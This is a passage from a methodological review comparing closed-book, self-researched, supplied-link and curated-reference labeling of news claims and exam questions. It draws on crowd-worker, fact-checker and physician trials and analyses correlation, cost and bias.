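Aslett and colleagues finished collecting data a year before ChatGPT appeared. According to figures cited in *Althea*, 42% of adults now use AI chatbots to search for information, up from a third two years earlier. The exact wording of a query may matter less with a chatbot, but the chatbot also chooses the sources and usually draws a conclusion from them.

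In the search experiments, searching the web made people too ready to believe, but following an early chatbot would have made them reject or doubt nearly everything. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses a 2024 experiment in which DeVerna and colleagues showed Americans political headlines with fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. The model recognised 90% of the false headlines, but it was unsure about 65% of the true ones and called another 20% of them false. A labeler who accepted only the headlines that the model called true would have accepted 15% of the true ones and at most 10% of the false ones. Current models are much more capable, so these error rates are a poor guide to their performance, but changing the tool can still change the direction of the labelers' mistakes.

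Talking with an AI may also affect the labels people later give without help. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people rated a news item as real or fake, discussed it with an AI and rated it again. One participant first judged a genuine report about an election in Kyrgyzstan to be fake, with 60% confidence, but was fully confident that it was real after the AI explained the country's politics. *Althea* describes a study, possibly the same one, in which such dialogue improved accuracy immediately but left people worse at unaided detection four weeks later. A project that collects labels under both rules should therefore be wary of closed-book labels from people who have recently worked with an AI assistant.

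### One claim, many possible searches

Two equally careful labelers can judge the famine article differently because one typed "famine" and the other typed "engineered famine". Their labels depend on their search habits and Google's results that day as well as on the claim. In the earlier formula for the variance of slow labels, both influences are part of e, the evidence a labeler finds. Averaging over more labelers reduces the effect of individual queries, but it won't remove an error caused by a data void, because everyone who uses those search terms finds much the same pages.

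Search results also change with time. More than two years after the 17 false articles from study 5 appeared, Elsweiler and colleagues had a language model write search queries about them. They removed any page published after the article, yet the remaining results had average NewsGuard scores of 94 to 95, well above the scores of the results that the original participants saw. The team suggests that publishers had taken down some of the false stories and that search engines had demoted others. Google has also introduced a warning for queries that return no credible information, as *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) describes. A researcher who repeats an old search therefore can't assume that the results match what the labeler saw.

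AI answers make the evidence even harder to reproduce. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), researchers used a browser extension to track the sources people visited when deciding whether to check a chatbot's answers. Participants could use any source, including search engines' AI summaries, and the researchers warn that two people asking the same question may have received different answers. Saving each query, its date and the full text of the results would at least preserve the evidence the labeler had available. The researchers suggest a laboratory experiment with a fixed set of sources, which would be easier to control but less like ordinary searching.

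## The same news articles judged with no research, own research and supplied links

In all five experiments by Aslett and colleagues, people who searched the web became more likely to believe false articles. But Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) found in *Informed Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation* that research improved people's judgments. They had paid workers judge the same 368 news articles under three rules and compared the ratings with those of professional journalists. Only the rule and the people changed, whereas the ThinkAgain team had used different questions for each rule.

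### Three rules for one set of articles

Two other studies of crowd judgments had already used most of the articles. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's software had picked out, mainly because they looked misleading, were spreading widely or concerned politics or health. *Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) used the most popular articles of the day, including many from low-quality news sites. The articles were at least some months old when Resnick's workers saw them.

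Mechanical Turk workers opened each article and rated it from 1 (not misleading at all) to 7 (false or extremely misleading). The no-research group did nothing more. The own-research group also searched for evidence and gave their search terms and a link to the best evidence they found. The supplied-links group opened links that own-research workers had found and chose the one with the best evidence. The team included links from both liberal and conservative workers so that people would see more than their own side's sources.

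Workers in the no-research group were told that they "need not" search, according to the instructions printed in a revised version of *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021, revised 2023). This was not a strict closed-book rule, and some workers may have searched anyway. If so, the measured benefit of research is probably too small. Workers in the own-research group had up to five minutes to search and had to paste a link only if they found a convincing page.

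In each group, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated every article, so each article received 54 ratings under each rule. Four journalists who had just finished a selective mid-career fellowship also rated the articles. One reported having too little information to judge 54 of the articles, and the team left those ratings out.

To score a crowd, the team averaged the ratings of a random group of workers and correlated the averages with one journalist's ratings across all articles. Two journalists' ratings correlated at 0.65 on average, so a crowd that reaches 0.65 predicts a journalist's ratings as well as another journalist does. The average of three journalists' ratings correlated with the fourth's at 0.73.

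| | No research | Own research | Supplied links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among workers | 0.422 | 0.458 | 0.510 |
| Correlation between liberal and conservative averages | 0.819 | 0.876 | 0.904 |
| One worker's correlation with a journalist | 0.463 | 0.521 | 0.524 |
| Workers needed to match one journalist | 7.69 | 3.40 | 3.80 |
| Workers needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | 15.22 | more than 54 |

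The number of workers is fractional because it marks the point where two curves cross. To check whether the results depended on a few unusual articles, the team redrew the set of articles at random 500 times. At every group size, own-research workers did better than no-research workers in all 500 redrawn sets. The claim that a crowd can match three journalists is less certain. Eighteen own-research workers beat three journalists in only 66% of the redrawn sets, although all 54 did so in 97%.

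The agreement in the table's first row is an intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in single ratings that comes from differences between articles. It is also the largest share that a predictor given only the article could explain. That limit is 42% without research, 46% with own research and 51% with supplied links. Searching apparently reduced disagreement overall, although it could have made the labels harder to predict because workers open different pages.

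### Why supplied links gave more agreement but weaker crowds

Supplied links produced the most agreement among workers, yet a crowd of 54 in that group still couldn't match three journalists. Let r be the correlation between one worker's ratings and a journalist's, and let ρ be the correlation between the ratings of two workers. If the workers are interchangeable, the average of k of them correlates with the journalist at

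r(k) = r / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The expression under the root is the variance of the averaged rating when each rating has variance 1. The term (1 − ρ)/k comes from the workers' individual quirks and shrinks toward zero as the group grows. The term ρ comes from whatever the workers have in common, including shared mistakes, and averaging doesn't reduce it. The crowd's correlation with the journalist therefore approaches r/√ρ as more workers are added.

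With the published agreement figures as ρ, this limit is 0.71 for no research, 0.77 for own research and 0.73 for supplied links. The formula is approximate and gives values about 0.01 too high at the group sizes that can be checked, but it ranks the three groups correctly. Compared with no research, own research raised the workers' agreement with the journalists (r) by 0.058 and their agreement with one another (ρ) by 0.036, which helped crowds of every size. Compared with own research, supplied links raised r by only 0.003 but ρ by 0.052.

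When people judge from the same evidence, they can make the same mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove. Suppose one of the supplied links leads to a blog that misquotes a hospital's report. Everyone who trusts the blog makes the same mistake, so it carries into the average of fifty people's judgments. If the fifty search for themselves, some will find the blog, some the report, and some nothing useful, so their mistakes partly cancel. Resnick and colleagues explain their result this way, though they didn't trace particular errors to particular links.

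The better rule depends on how many labels a project can collect per item. Supplied links did better than own research in 71.5% of the redrawn sets with a single worker per article, but own research did better in 98.4% with five workers. The team suspects it would work best to have people search for themselves and also see links found by others, especially by people with different politics.

### Extra time and a harder entrance test

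Workers in both research groups spent more time on each article, and the team paid them twice as much for it. The comparison therefore mixes the gain from time with the gain from sources. To separate them, the team would have needed a slow closed-book group, with five minutes per article but no searching and no links. Having to produce a link may also make people more careful, whether or not they find anything. An individual worker needn't search to get the improvement, though, because one in the supplied-links group who read other people's links did as well as one who searched.

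The groups also differed in which workers qualified. To qualify, workers had to pass a quiz about the instructions within two attempts and answer at least two of four political knowledge questions correctly. The own-research instructions were more complicated, and more people failed the quiz. Of the 2,185 people randomly assigned to that group, 622 qualified (28%), compared with 623 of 1,530 (41%) in the no-research group. If the own-research quiz had been as easy, about 890 people would have qualified, so the harder quiz removed roughly three in ten of them. Those removed were probably less careful than average. More of the qualified own-research workers then went on to do the rating, so the final groups may have differed in other ways too.

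Choosing better workers can reduce the number a crowd needs, even without any research. When Allen and colleagues kept only the half of their participants who knew more about politics, the number needed to agree with fact-checkers as well as fact-checkers agreed with each other fell by roughly half. When workers did their own research, the number needed to match a journalist fell by slightly more than half, from 7.69 to 3.40. Selection could therefore explain a good part of that drop, although the harder quiz removed fewer people and didn't sort them by political knowledge.

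Two other results make it unlikely that selection explains everything. In the study by Allen and colleagues, selecting better participants didn't significantly improve a crowd of 26, but own research improved crowds of every size up to 54. Supplied-links workers also matched own-research workers individually, although Resnick and colleagues report an unusually low pass rate only for own research. A cleaner design would give everyone the same quiz before assigning the rule.

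### Journalists who had also searched

The journalists used the own-research interface, so their reference labels are open-book. A worker and a journalist who type similar queries may read the same page. If that page is wrong, both may make the same mistake, and the worker's label is then scored as accurate.

Let T be how misleading an article really is. Let the worker's rating be W = T + a and the journalist's J = T + b, where a and b are errors unrelated to T. The correlation between the two ratings is

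[Var(T) + Cov(a, b)] / √(Var(W) × Var(J))

Research can raise this by making the worker's errors smaller, which reduces Var(W). It can also do so by making them more like the journalist's, which increases Cov(a, b), even if the worker is no closer to the truth. The published correlations can't show how much each contributes, and neither can the rise in agreement among workers, because shared errors also increase agreement.

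An open-book standard does not guarantee that open-book labelers will look better. The fact-checkers in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues also did research, yet searching moved ordinary people further from the fact-checkers' verdicts on false articles. Whether the bias matters also depends on the purpose. The labels suit a developer who wants to predict what a journalist would say after five minutes of searching. Someone who wants to know how much research improves accuracy needs a standard that doesn't come from the same search results. Fact-checkers who telephone the original sources could provide one, but members of the *Moderating with the Mob* team wrote in *A Modest Ox* (2021), a Tech Policy Press article, that this was too expensive for their study.

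With their own research, about seven liberal workers matched three journalists, fewer than half as many as a balanced crowd needed. Even 18 conservatives could not match two journalists under any rule, though research helped them a lot. Without it, 18 conservatives were not enough to match one journalist, but 5.48 were enough with their own research and 9.68 with supplied links. Liberals may have judged these articles more accurately, or they may have trusted the same outlets as the journalists, and either would produce much the same scores.

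Political articles also show that research can increase agreement without much improving accuracy. Among the political articles from Facebook, the correlation between liberal and conservative averages rose from 0.69 without research to 0.81 with it. Yet the results in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence* show almost no gain from research on political articles when measured against a journalist's rating. Averaging a balanced crowd may have already cancelled out much of the partisanship. If liberals rate an article a point too high and conservatives a point too low, their average is already right, and bringing the two sides together leaves it unchanged. Journalists' ratings may also be a weaker standard for these articles. The ratings of the fact-checkers hired by Allen and colleagues correlated at only 0.56 on political articles, compared with 0.69 on others.

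In the University of Michigan press release *Reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers' misinformation judgments, reduces partisan bias* (2023), Resnick recommends using crowd judgments as ground truth when journalists are unavailable or too expensive, but only if the workers search first. That seems reasonable for non-political articles that have been online for months. But anyone who uses such labels to compare closed-book and open-book workers will build the same bias into that comparison.

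### What a label costs

Resnick and colleagues paid $0.50 per article for each rating without research and $1 for each rating in either research group. Their results put the number of no-research workers needed to match a single journalist at 7.69. Rounded up to eight, those workers would cost $4, the same as the four workers the paper says are needed from either research group. The paper's text instead gives eleven no-research workers at a cost of $5.50, which makes research look cheaper, and the 2023 revision still has that figure.

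At this level of quality the two rules therefore cost the same, although the research crowd is a little more reliable. According to *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence*, eight no-research workers beat one journalist in 58% of redrawn article sets, and four own-research workers did so in 88%. The formula for r(k) gives a rough idea of what happens with other budgets:

| Payment per article | No research | Own research |
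|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 workers, 0.55 | 1 worker, 0.52 |
| $2 | 4 workers, 0.62 | 2 workers, 0.61 |
| $4 | 8 workers, 0.66 | 4 workers, 0.68 |
| $16 | 32 workers, 0.70 | 16 workers, 0.74 |

Each correlation estimates how well the crowd predicts a journalist's rating. For $1, two no-research ratings are slightly better than one researched rating. At around $2, the two methods are about equal. With more money, researched ratings are better, because adding workers to a no-research crowd then improves it very little. All 54 no-research ratings would cost $27 and still not match two journalists.

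The price of labels made with supplied links is misleading because it leaves out the cost of finding the links, which the team had already paid the own-research workers to do. A project that wanted only this kind of label would have to pay for some research first, and its cost per label would depend on how many people used each set of links.

### Less information and fresher news

Allen and colleagues gave their workers less information than the no-research group had. The 1,128 participants saw only the headline and opening sentence of each article, and half of them also saw the publisher's web domain. A rating took 35.7 seconds on average, which is close to the limit for a fast label. Three professional fact-checkers researched the articles, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

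The team reported that small crowds agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. With the domain shown, 22 workers correlated at 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average rating, while single fact-checkers correlated with each other at only 0.62. But the comparison favours the crowd. As Resnick and colleagues point out, an average of several fact-checkers is less noisy than one fact-checker and so easier to predict. If the fact-checkers are interchangeable, one can convert the crowd's score into a correlation with a single fact-checker:

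0.66 × √(0.62 + 0.38/3) ≈ 0.57

On equal terms, 22 people who had read only headlines and opening sentences did worse than one fact-checker, while eight workers who did no research but had opened the whole article matched one journalist. Access to the full text probably explains part of this difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the articles only partly overlapped and the workers and experts were different.

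In a controlled comparison by Aslett, Godel and colleagues, *Testing The Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, people judged fresh articles from either the headline and opening or the whole text, with or without the source. Both the whole text and the source helped them tell true articles from false ones. Encouraging people to search raised belief in true and false articles by about the same amount. For fresh news, it may therefore be safer to use extra time to read the whole article than to search for other pages about it.

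Allen and colleagues calculate that ten headline ratings cost about $0.90. A conversion like the one above suggests that a crowd of ten correlates with a single fact-checker at about 0.5. One worker doing their own research cost $1 and correlated with a journalist at 0.52. The two correlations come from different experts and partly different articles, so they show only that many fast labels can be worth about as much as one slow label.

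Godel and colleagues had ordinary Americans and professional fact-checkers evaluate 135 news articles within 72 hours of publication, and the crowds read the full text. Tech Policy Press reports that simple crowds gave the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time. A single fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. Crowds of people who knew a lot about politics reached 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining answers reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for a fact-checker on the same articles.

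This looks much worse than the result for Resnick's no-research crowds, which needed only eight people to match a journalist. One possible reason is freshness, since people who read an article a year later may already have heard how the story turned out. Another is that the 135 articles all came from low-quality sites, and unpublished work by the team suggests that people judge mainstream articles much better. The scoring also differed. Godel and colleagues compared crowds with the verdict of the full panel of fact-checkers, but had to compare each fact-checker with a smaller panel. A smaller panel's verdict is less stable, which probably made the single fact-checker look worse than a fair comparison would. The crowds' real shortfall may therefore be larger than the published one, although the team's tie-breaking rule could have had the opposite effect.

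### Why research helped here but did harm in the search experiments

Neither the age of the articles nor their origin seems to explain much of the difference in results. Resnick and colleagues warn that searching might help less soon after an article appears, but Aslett and colleagues found that it did almost as much harm when the articles were several months old. The two sets of articles probably overlap, because much the same team collected them for *Moderating with the Mob* and for the search experiments, using the same daily procedure and partly in the same months. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence* reports that research also improved judgments of articles from fringe sites, so the benefit isn't confined to the easier Facebook articles.

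The link requirement explains even less, because both teams asked for a link. Resnick's workers were freer to leave the link box empty, but Aslett and colleagues found similar effects with differently worded instructions.

Research raised a single worker's correlation with a journalist from 0.463 to 0.521, so the benefit doesn't require averaging over a crowd either. Averaging wouldn't remove a tendency to believe false articles if most of the workers who searched shared it.

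Screening is harder to rule out. Resnick's workers had to pass two quizzes, while Aslett and colleagues removed only people who failed attention checks. Recruiting on Mechanical Turk doesn't explain the different results, because the experiment in which searching did the most harm also recruited there. But people with lower digital literacy were more likely to paste a headline into Google, and a quiz about complicated instructions may have kept some of them out. Screening would improve all three groups, so it can explain the disagreement only if searching helps people who pass such quizzes and misleads people who fail them, which neither team tested.

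Practice may also matter. The 368 articles received 54 ratings each, or 19,872 in total, so the 622 qualified own-research workers must have rated at least 32 articles each on average. People in the search experiments judged at most three. Someone on their thirtieth search may have learned which kinds of pages to ignore, but this too is untested.

The two teams also scored different things. Aslett and colleagues mainly measured how often people believed false articles. The other team used a correlation, which measures whether people put the articles in the right order and with the right spacing. If searching moved every article's rating one point towards "true", belief in false articles would rise but the correlation wouldn't change. If it moved the ratings of true articles further than those of false ones, the correlation would usually improve.

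In all five search experiments, searching raised belief in true articles from low-quality sites by 1 to 12 percentage points more than it raised belief in false articles. These differences have no published intervals, and the smallest could easily be chance. Belief in true articles from mainstream sites rose less than belief in false articles in every study, but most people already believed the true mainstream articles. A set with many true articles from low-quality sites can therefore show a benefit from searching even if searching also leads people to believe more of the false articles.

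Different scoring is the best-supported explanation, but probably not a complete one. In both research groups, workers reached a consensus on many more articles than without research, at both ends of the scale. Some articles with middling ratings without research were rated clearly false or extremely misleading with it, which a general shift towards belief would not produce.

The ratings that Resnick and colleagues collected could help explain why the two teams' results differ. One could compare the average ratings that the no-research and own-research workers gave to the articles the journalists rated as most misleading. If the own-research workers rated these articles as less misleading than the no-research workers did, the two teams observed the same effect and scored it differently. If they rated them as more misleading, research made Resnick's workers more sceptical of false articles,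 and the difference between the teams' results must come from the people or the task.

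## A medical examination that varied time and reference access separately

The workers who researched news articles for Resnick and colleagues had both more time and more information, so we can't tell how much of their improvement came from each. Lipner, Brossman and colleagues (2017) varied the two separately in *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics*. They randomly assigned 825 American physicians to four versions of a trial examination with the same questions. Two groups worked from memory, one with the usual time and one with extra time. The other two groups, split between the same two time limits, could consult UpToDate, an electronic reference that summarises medical evidence for practising doctors.

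The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies specialists in the field and tests them again during their careers, funded the work. Physicians had complained that a closed-book test doesn't resemble their practice, where they look things up. ABIM wanted to know whether an examination with a reference would still separate strong candidates from weak ones, which is a different question from how much the reference helps.

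### Four groups with similar time limits

Kuehn (2017), reporting for Medscape, gives the time limits as two hours and two hours fifteen minutes. The test had 120 questions in two modules of 60, according to I.M. Matters' *‘Open-book’ format does not appear to affect MOC test performance* (2017), a news item from the American College of Physicians. The limits presumably apply to each module, because the closed-book physicians averaged 79.2 seconds per question, or 2 hours 38 minutes for the whole test, which is longer than either limit. A recruitment notice, AST's *Help ABIM Explore the Possibility of Open-book Assessments*, told physicians to expect five hours, including a break and a tutorial.

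| | Closed book | Open book (UpToDate) |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed per question | 120 or 135 seconds | 120 or 135 seconds |
| Average time used | 79.2 seconds | 110.3 seconds |
| Average discrimination (95% interval) | 0.34 (0.32–0.35) | 0.39 (0.37–0.41) |

The design has the same layout as the four cells FC, FO, SC and SO, but none of the groups gave fast labels, so the trial compares slow answers with answers given under a slightly longer time limit. The extra time was only 15 seconds per question, and closed-book physicians used 62% of the time they had (assuming groups of equal size). Most of them didn't need more time, so a small difference between the two closed-book groups would be weak evidence about the value of thinking for longer.

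The comparison between open and closed book is much better. At each time limit, the difference in scores is an information gain. But the abstract by Lipner and colleagues gives no average scores for the four groups or for open and closed book overall, so readers can't calculate the two gains or the interaction from it. The team concludes that the reference "did not adversely affect test performance", which rules out serious harm but doesn't show how large any benefit was.

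ABIM (2017) expected open-book testing to have minimal impact on the pass rate. This is weak evidence about the average gain in scores, because the pass rate changes only when candidates cross the pass mark. If UpToDate mainly helped physicians who would have passed anyway, the average score could rise noticeably without changing who passes.

The interaction would be hard to measure precisely even with all four scores. Suppose N people are divided equally among the groups and their scores have standard deviation σ. The standard errors are then

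access effect, averaged over both time limits: 2σ/√N

interaction: 4σ/√N

With 825 people and an invented σ of 8 percentage points, the standard errors are 0.56 points for the access effect and 1.11 points for the interaction. The 95% interval around the interaction would extend 2.2 points either way, so a true interaction of 2 points could easily go undetected. A labeling project would need four times as many labelers to estimate the interaction as precisely as the access effect.

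### How long physicians used the reference

I.M. Matters reports that physicians opened UpToDate on 45% of the questions. The open-book groups took an average of 31.1 seconds longer per question. If questions answered without a lookup took as long as they did under the closed-book rule, each lookup added about 69 seconds (31.1 / 0.45). Physicians may have spent longer than that reading, since some of the reading probably replaced time they would have spent thinking.

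This is very quick. *UpToDate versus DynaMed*, a comparison of two medical references, found that people needed an average of 304 seconds to find the answer to a clinical question in UpToDate. The examination's multiple-choice format probably helped, because a physician who has narrowed the options to two drugs may need to check only one fact. Some lookups may also have ended without an answer, and only 54% of the physicians who completed a survey afterwards said they had enough time to look things up.

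Extra time therefore probably mattered more to the physicians with UpToDate than to those without it, which would make the interaction positive. *Effects and Unforeseen Consequences of Accessing References* (2018) also suggests this. It compared 546 physicians in a medical subspecialty who took real examinations between 2013 and 2016, some with access to references. After adjustment for scores on their first certification examination, those with access averaged 534 points and those without averaged 473. The standard errors were 6.8 and 4.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the physicians with references were also about 13 times as likely to finish a section with less than a minute left.

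The 61-point difference therefore reflects the net benefit of references, after accounting for the time people spent looking things up. It might have been larger with a looser time limit. It might also be partly due to other differences between the groups, because the researchers did not assign access at random, and adjusting for a test taken years earlier removes only some of those differences.

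### Stronger physicians gained more

One might expect a reference to narrow the gap between physicians, since those who know less have more to look up. The gap widened instead. Lipner and colleagues measured it with item response theory, a family of statistical models for test answers. In a common version, a physician of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

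where b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. Average discrimination was 0.34 with the book closed and 0.39 with it open, and the intervals do not overlap.

The difference is statistically clear but small in practice. On a question that an average physician answers correctly half the time, a physician one standard deviation above average would be right about 58% of the time at a discrimination of 0.34 and 60% at 0.39. (Some versions of the model multiply discrimination by 1.7, which would make these figures 64% and 66%.) The team also found that a single underlying ability accounted for most of the pattern of answers with or without UpToDate, so the open-book test had apparently not become a test of searching.

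One plausible reason is that stronger physicians know better what to look up. *Assessing open-book examination in medical education* (Zagury-Orly and Durning, 2020) points out that an effective search takes some background knowledge. A physician who suspects the right disease can go straight to the article on it, while one who doesn't must start from a list of symptoms. Stronger physicians may also answer familiar questions quickly and so have more of the two hours left for lookups. A time limit on each question, like the ones in ThinkAgain, would remove the second advantage and show how much of the gap remains.

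The average gain from reference access depends on who uses the reference. A project can't apply a figure measured on specialists to crowd workers, even if both groups get the same reference and the same amount of time.

Steven Weinberger, then an emeritus executive of the American College of Physicians, objected in an accompanying editorial that discrimination was the wrong priority. I.M. Matters quotes him as wanting an examination that finds important gaps in a physician's knowledge and lets the physician close them. His objection also applies to labeling. Discrimination helps a developer choose labelers, but a developer who already has them wants to know how many more of their labels would be right with a reference.

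### Why open books often failed to raise scores

Older research on examinations seems to suggest that access to references does not improve performance. *Comparing open-book and closed-book examinations* (Durning, Dong and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 37 studies published up to June 2013, 30 of which dealt with performance. Scores were typically similar in the two formats, or higher in closed-book examinations. This seems odd at first, because open-book candidates can choose not to use the book and so should do at least as well.

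Preparation probably explains much of it. When students prepared differently for the two formats, they tended to study more for the closed-book one. In most of the studies, students also had little or no experience with open-book exams, so they may have misjudged how much they could look up in the time. Physicians might also spend less time preparing for an open-book test, as 43% of those surveyed after Lipner's trial said they would. Teachers can also set harder questions when books are allowed, which makes scores on different exams hard to compare.

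The review's results on scores are poor evidence about labels, because labelers seldom study for a batch of news claims and a well-designed experiment gives everyone the same items. Preparation could still matter in a months-long project, since labelers who can always look up a point of tax law have less reason to learn it.

The review's more useful finding is that open-book examinations took 10% to 60% longer in three studies, a range that includes the 39% in the physician trial. At 39%, a project with a fixed number of paid hours would get 28% fewer labels open-book than closed-book. Durning and colleagues infer that a closed-book test lasting the same number of hours would be more reliable because it has room for more questions.

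The trial suggests that this advantage can be small. In the model above, each question adds a²P(1 − P) to the precision of a test's ability estimate. Raising a from 0.34 to 0.39 increases a² by about 32%, which nearly makes up for the 39% longer time. By this rough calculation, which assumes equally difficult questions, an hour of open-book testing measures ability about 5% less precisely than an hour of closed-book testing. A project that screens its labelers with test questions could therefore use either rule and need about the same testing time to reach a given precision.

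More recent studies have found higher scores with books open. *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* (Davies, McLean and colleagues, 2021) compared 320 second-year medical students who took a closed-book examination in 2019 with 337 who took one at home in 2020 with free use of the internet. The odds of a correct answer were 2.2 times as high in 2020, which would raise a score of 70% to 84%. But the 2020 students were a different group, tested in the first year of a pandemic, and at home they could also have consulted each other. *Comparison of Open-Book and Closed-Book Examinations and Nursing Students’ Perceptions* (Joseph, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 nursing students on neonatal resuscitation and found average scores of 13 with books and 10 without.

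Davies and colleagues also sorted their questions into those that require remembering a fact and those that require understanding or applying one. Labeling projects could sort their items the same way. Reference access should help most with items that depend on a single fact, such as the size of a state budget, and less when the labeler has the facts and must decide what they imply.

### A curated reference is not the open web

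Access to UpToDate falls between the open-book rule and the supplied-evidence rule, because physicians chose which articles to read but editors had already decided what the collection contained. A badly worded search could waste a physician's time, but it could not lead to a page written to deceive, as searches about recent news sometimes do.

ABIM picked UpToDate, a reference that most of its candidates already knew. In the survey after the trial, 90% said they used it in their practice. Lipner (2018), in *Physician Driven Change*, cites that figure in explaining why ABIM added UpToDate to its real examinations. More than 4,000 physicians tried it there in the first spring, and some reported that it loaded slowly. With two minutes per question, a ten-second delay would noticeably cut the time for a lookup.

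The choice of reference makes a large difference even among medical sources. *To Compare PubMed Clinical Queries and UpToDate in Teaching Information Mastery* describes a crossover trial in which medical residents in Tehran answered clinical questions with UpToDate and with a search tool for PubMed, an index of research papers. They found answers to 76% of the questions with UpToDate, in a median of 17 minutes, and to 43% with PubMed, in 29 minutes. PubMed isn't full of misinformation, but its users have to work out what the papers add up to, whereas UpToDate's writers have already done that work.

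Two edited references can differ mostly in speed. In the comparison of UpToDate with DynaMed, people answered equally accurately with both but took 155 seconds longer with DynaMed. Maggio et al. (2019) reviewed research on electronic references for clinicians and found that these references were associated with more success in answering clinical questions than other resources, with mixed effects on speed. An information gain is therefore specific to the source used, and an experimenter who reports one should name the source and say how well the labelers knew it.

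A shared reference has the same drawback as the links supplied to Resnick's workers, because everyone who relies on an outdated UpToDate article makes the same mistake. Many subjects, such as yesterday's news, also have no edited reference for labelers to consult.

### What physicians can't show about labelers

As a test of reference access, the trial avoids most of the faults of the labeling studies. Every group got the same questions, physicians were randomly assigned to have the reference or not, and nobody answered a question twice, so nobody could anchor on an earlier answer. The physicians also worked in test centres, where secret lookups are much harder than at home.

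The examination's questions, however, had agreed answers. Examination boards try to write questions with one defensible answer, and an edited reference often contains it. Labeling projects also need judgments on items that experts disagree about. In the search experiments, for example, professional fact-checkers agreed only moderately on the fresh articles. On such items, a labeler can find good sources, read them carefully and still not match the reference label.

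The participants were volunteers whose results did not count towards certification, and Lipner and colleagues acknowledge that these volunteers may have tried less hard than they would in a real examination. People who don't much care about the outcome may skip lookups, which would make reference access look less valuable. Paid labelers may behave similarly, since an extra minute of reading rarely earns them anything.

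ABIM also had an interest in the outcome. Three of the four researchers worked for ABIM, which had announced in March 2017, months before the results appeared, that it would allow references in some examinations. The publisher of UpToDate supplied the reference and stood to win a contract. These interests are no reason to doubt the random assignment or the recorded times, but an independent team might have emphasized more how much the reference improved the answers.

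## Fact-checking through a search engine that records each step

The physician trial recorded how often people opened a reference. In a study of political claims, Kevin Roitero, Michael Soprano, Gianluca Demartini, Stefano Mizzaro and others at the University of Udine in Italy and two Australian universities also recorded which page each person relied on. They built a search engine into the labeling page and logged how workers used it. Evans and colleagues had proposed such a log after ThinkAgain, and Aslett and colleagues kept one with a browser plug-in. Roitero and colleagues also removed the fact-checkers' own sites from the search results and tried to predict the fact-checkers' verdicts from the searches.

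### From the claim to the submitted page

Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, used 120 statements by American politicians from PolitiFact and 60 by Australian politicians from RMIT ABC Fact Check, a project of RMIT University and the Australian Broadcasting Corporation. One of the Australian statements was Tony Abbott's 2014 claim that scrapping the carbon tax would leave every household $550 a year better off. The team chose equal numbers of statements from each of PolitiFact's six labels, which range from "pants on fire" to "true", and from each of the three groups of Australian verdicts.

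About 600 American workers on Mechanical Turk answered questions about their background and took a short version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each then judged nine of the statements, plus one obviously true and one obviously false statement as checks. For every statement, the worker saw the speaker and the year, searched with the team's engine, which used Microsoft's Bing, chose a rating and submitted the URL of a page that justified it. A script logged each query, page selection, click on a rating and move to the next statement.

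The team tested rating scales with 3, 6 and 101 levels. Ten workers rated each statement on each scale, for 5,400 ratings in all. The scale made little difference to how well the ratings matched the experts', but only 25% of workers completed the task with 101 levels, compared with 33% to 35% with the others. Most of the rest gave up and some failed the checks, so the labels on every scale come from the minority who persisted.

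These labels are also quick for open-book work. The team paid $1.50 and aimed for at least $7.25 an hour, which allows about twelve minutes for the questionnaire and eleven statements, or less than 70 seconds per statement. For *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), Soprano, Roitero and colleagues gave the same 180 statements to 200 new workers, who took 85 seconds on average to rate a statement and find a page. That is longer than a fast label allows but far less than the eight minutes ThinkAgain players had.

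### Keeping the answer out of the results

The experts' verdicts were on the open web, so a worker who pasted a claim into an ordinary search engine could have found the label the team would use to score the answer. To prevent this, the team's engine left out pages from the fact-checkers' sites.

Without such a filter, an open-book task can turn into looking up the reference label. Suppose workers copy a share s of their labels from the fact-checker and judge the rest themselves with accuracy A. Then

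measured accuracy = s + (1 − s) × A

In an invented example, workers copy 20% of their labels from the fact-checker (s = 0.20) and are 70% accurate when they judge the evidence themselves (A = 0.70), so measured accuracy is 0.76. If closed-book workers score 0.64, web access appears to add 12 points, but it added only 6 for workers who judged the evidence. The other 6 come from scoring copied verdicts against themselves. Copying does no harm if a project only wants correct labels, but the project is then paying for labels that PolitiFact has already published. The measured accuracy also wouldn't carry over to claims that nobody has checked.

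The filter missed FactCheck, another American fact-checking site, which accounted for 8% to 9% of choices among the most-used sites. Roitero and colleagues also give the blocked Australian site an address ending in .com.au, although ABC's pages end in .net.au. This is probably a misprint, since ABC isn't listed among the most-used sites, but if the engine used the printed address, the Australian verdicts could still have appeared in the results.

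Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *The COVID-19 Infodemic*, applied the method to recent claims about the pandemic and also asked workers for a written justification. Soprano's doctoral thesis, *In Crowd Veritas* (2023, revised 2025), lists the sites these workers used. The engine blocked PolitiFact, but Snopes supplied about 12% of the chosen pages, FactCheck 7%, the Raleigh broadcaster WRAL 7% and the *Austin American-Statesman* 5%. Soprano suggests that WRAL ranked high because of where the workers lived. WRAL and the *Statesman* may also have ranked high because they have been local partners of PolitiFact and have published its fact-checks on their own sites, where a filter on PolitiFact's address wouldn't catch them.

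The filter also worked only inside the team's engine, so an open-book rule that forbids a source still needs some enforcement. In the 2021 study, workers could submit only pages that the engine had returned, but they could still read PolitiFact's verdict in another tab and then submit a different page.

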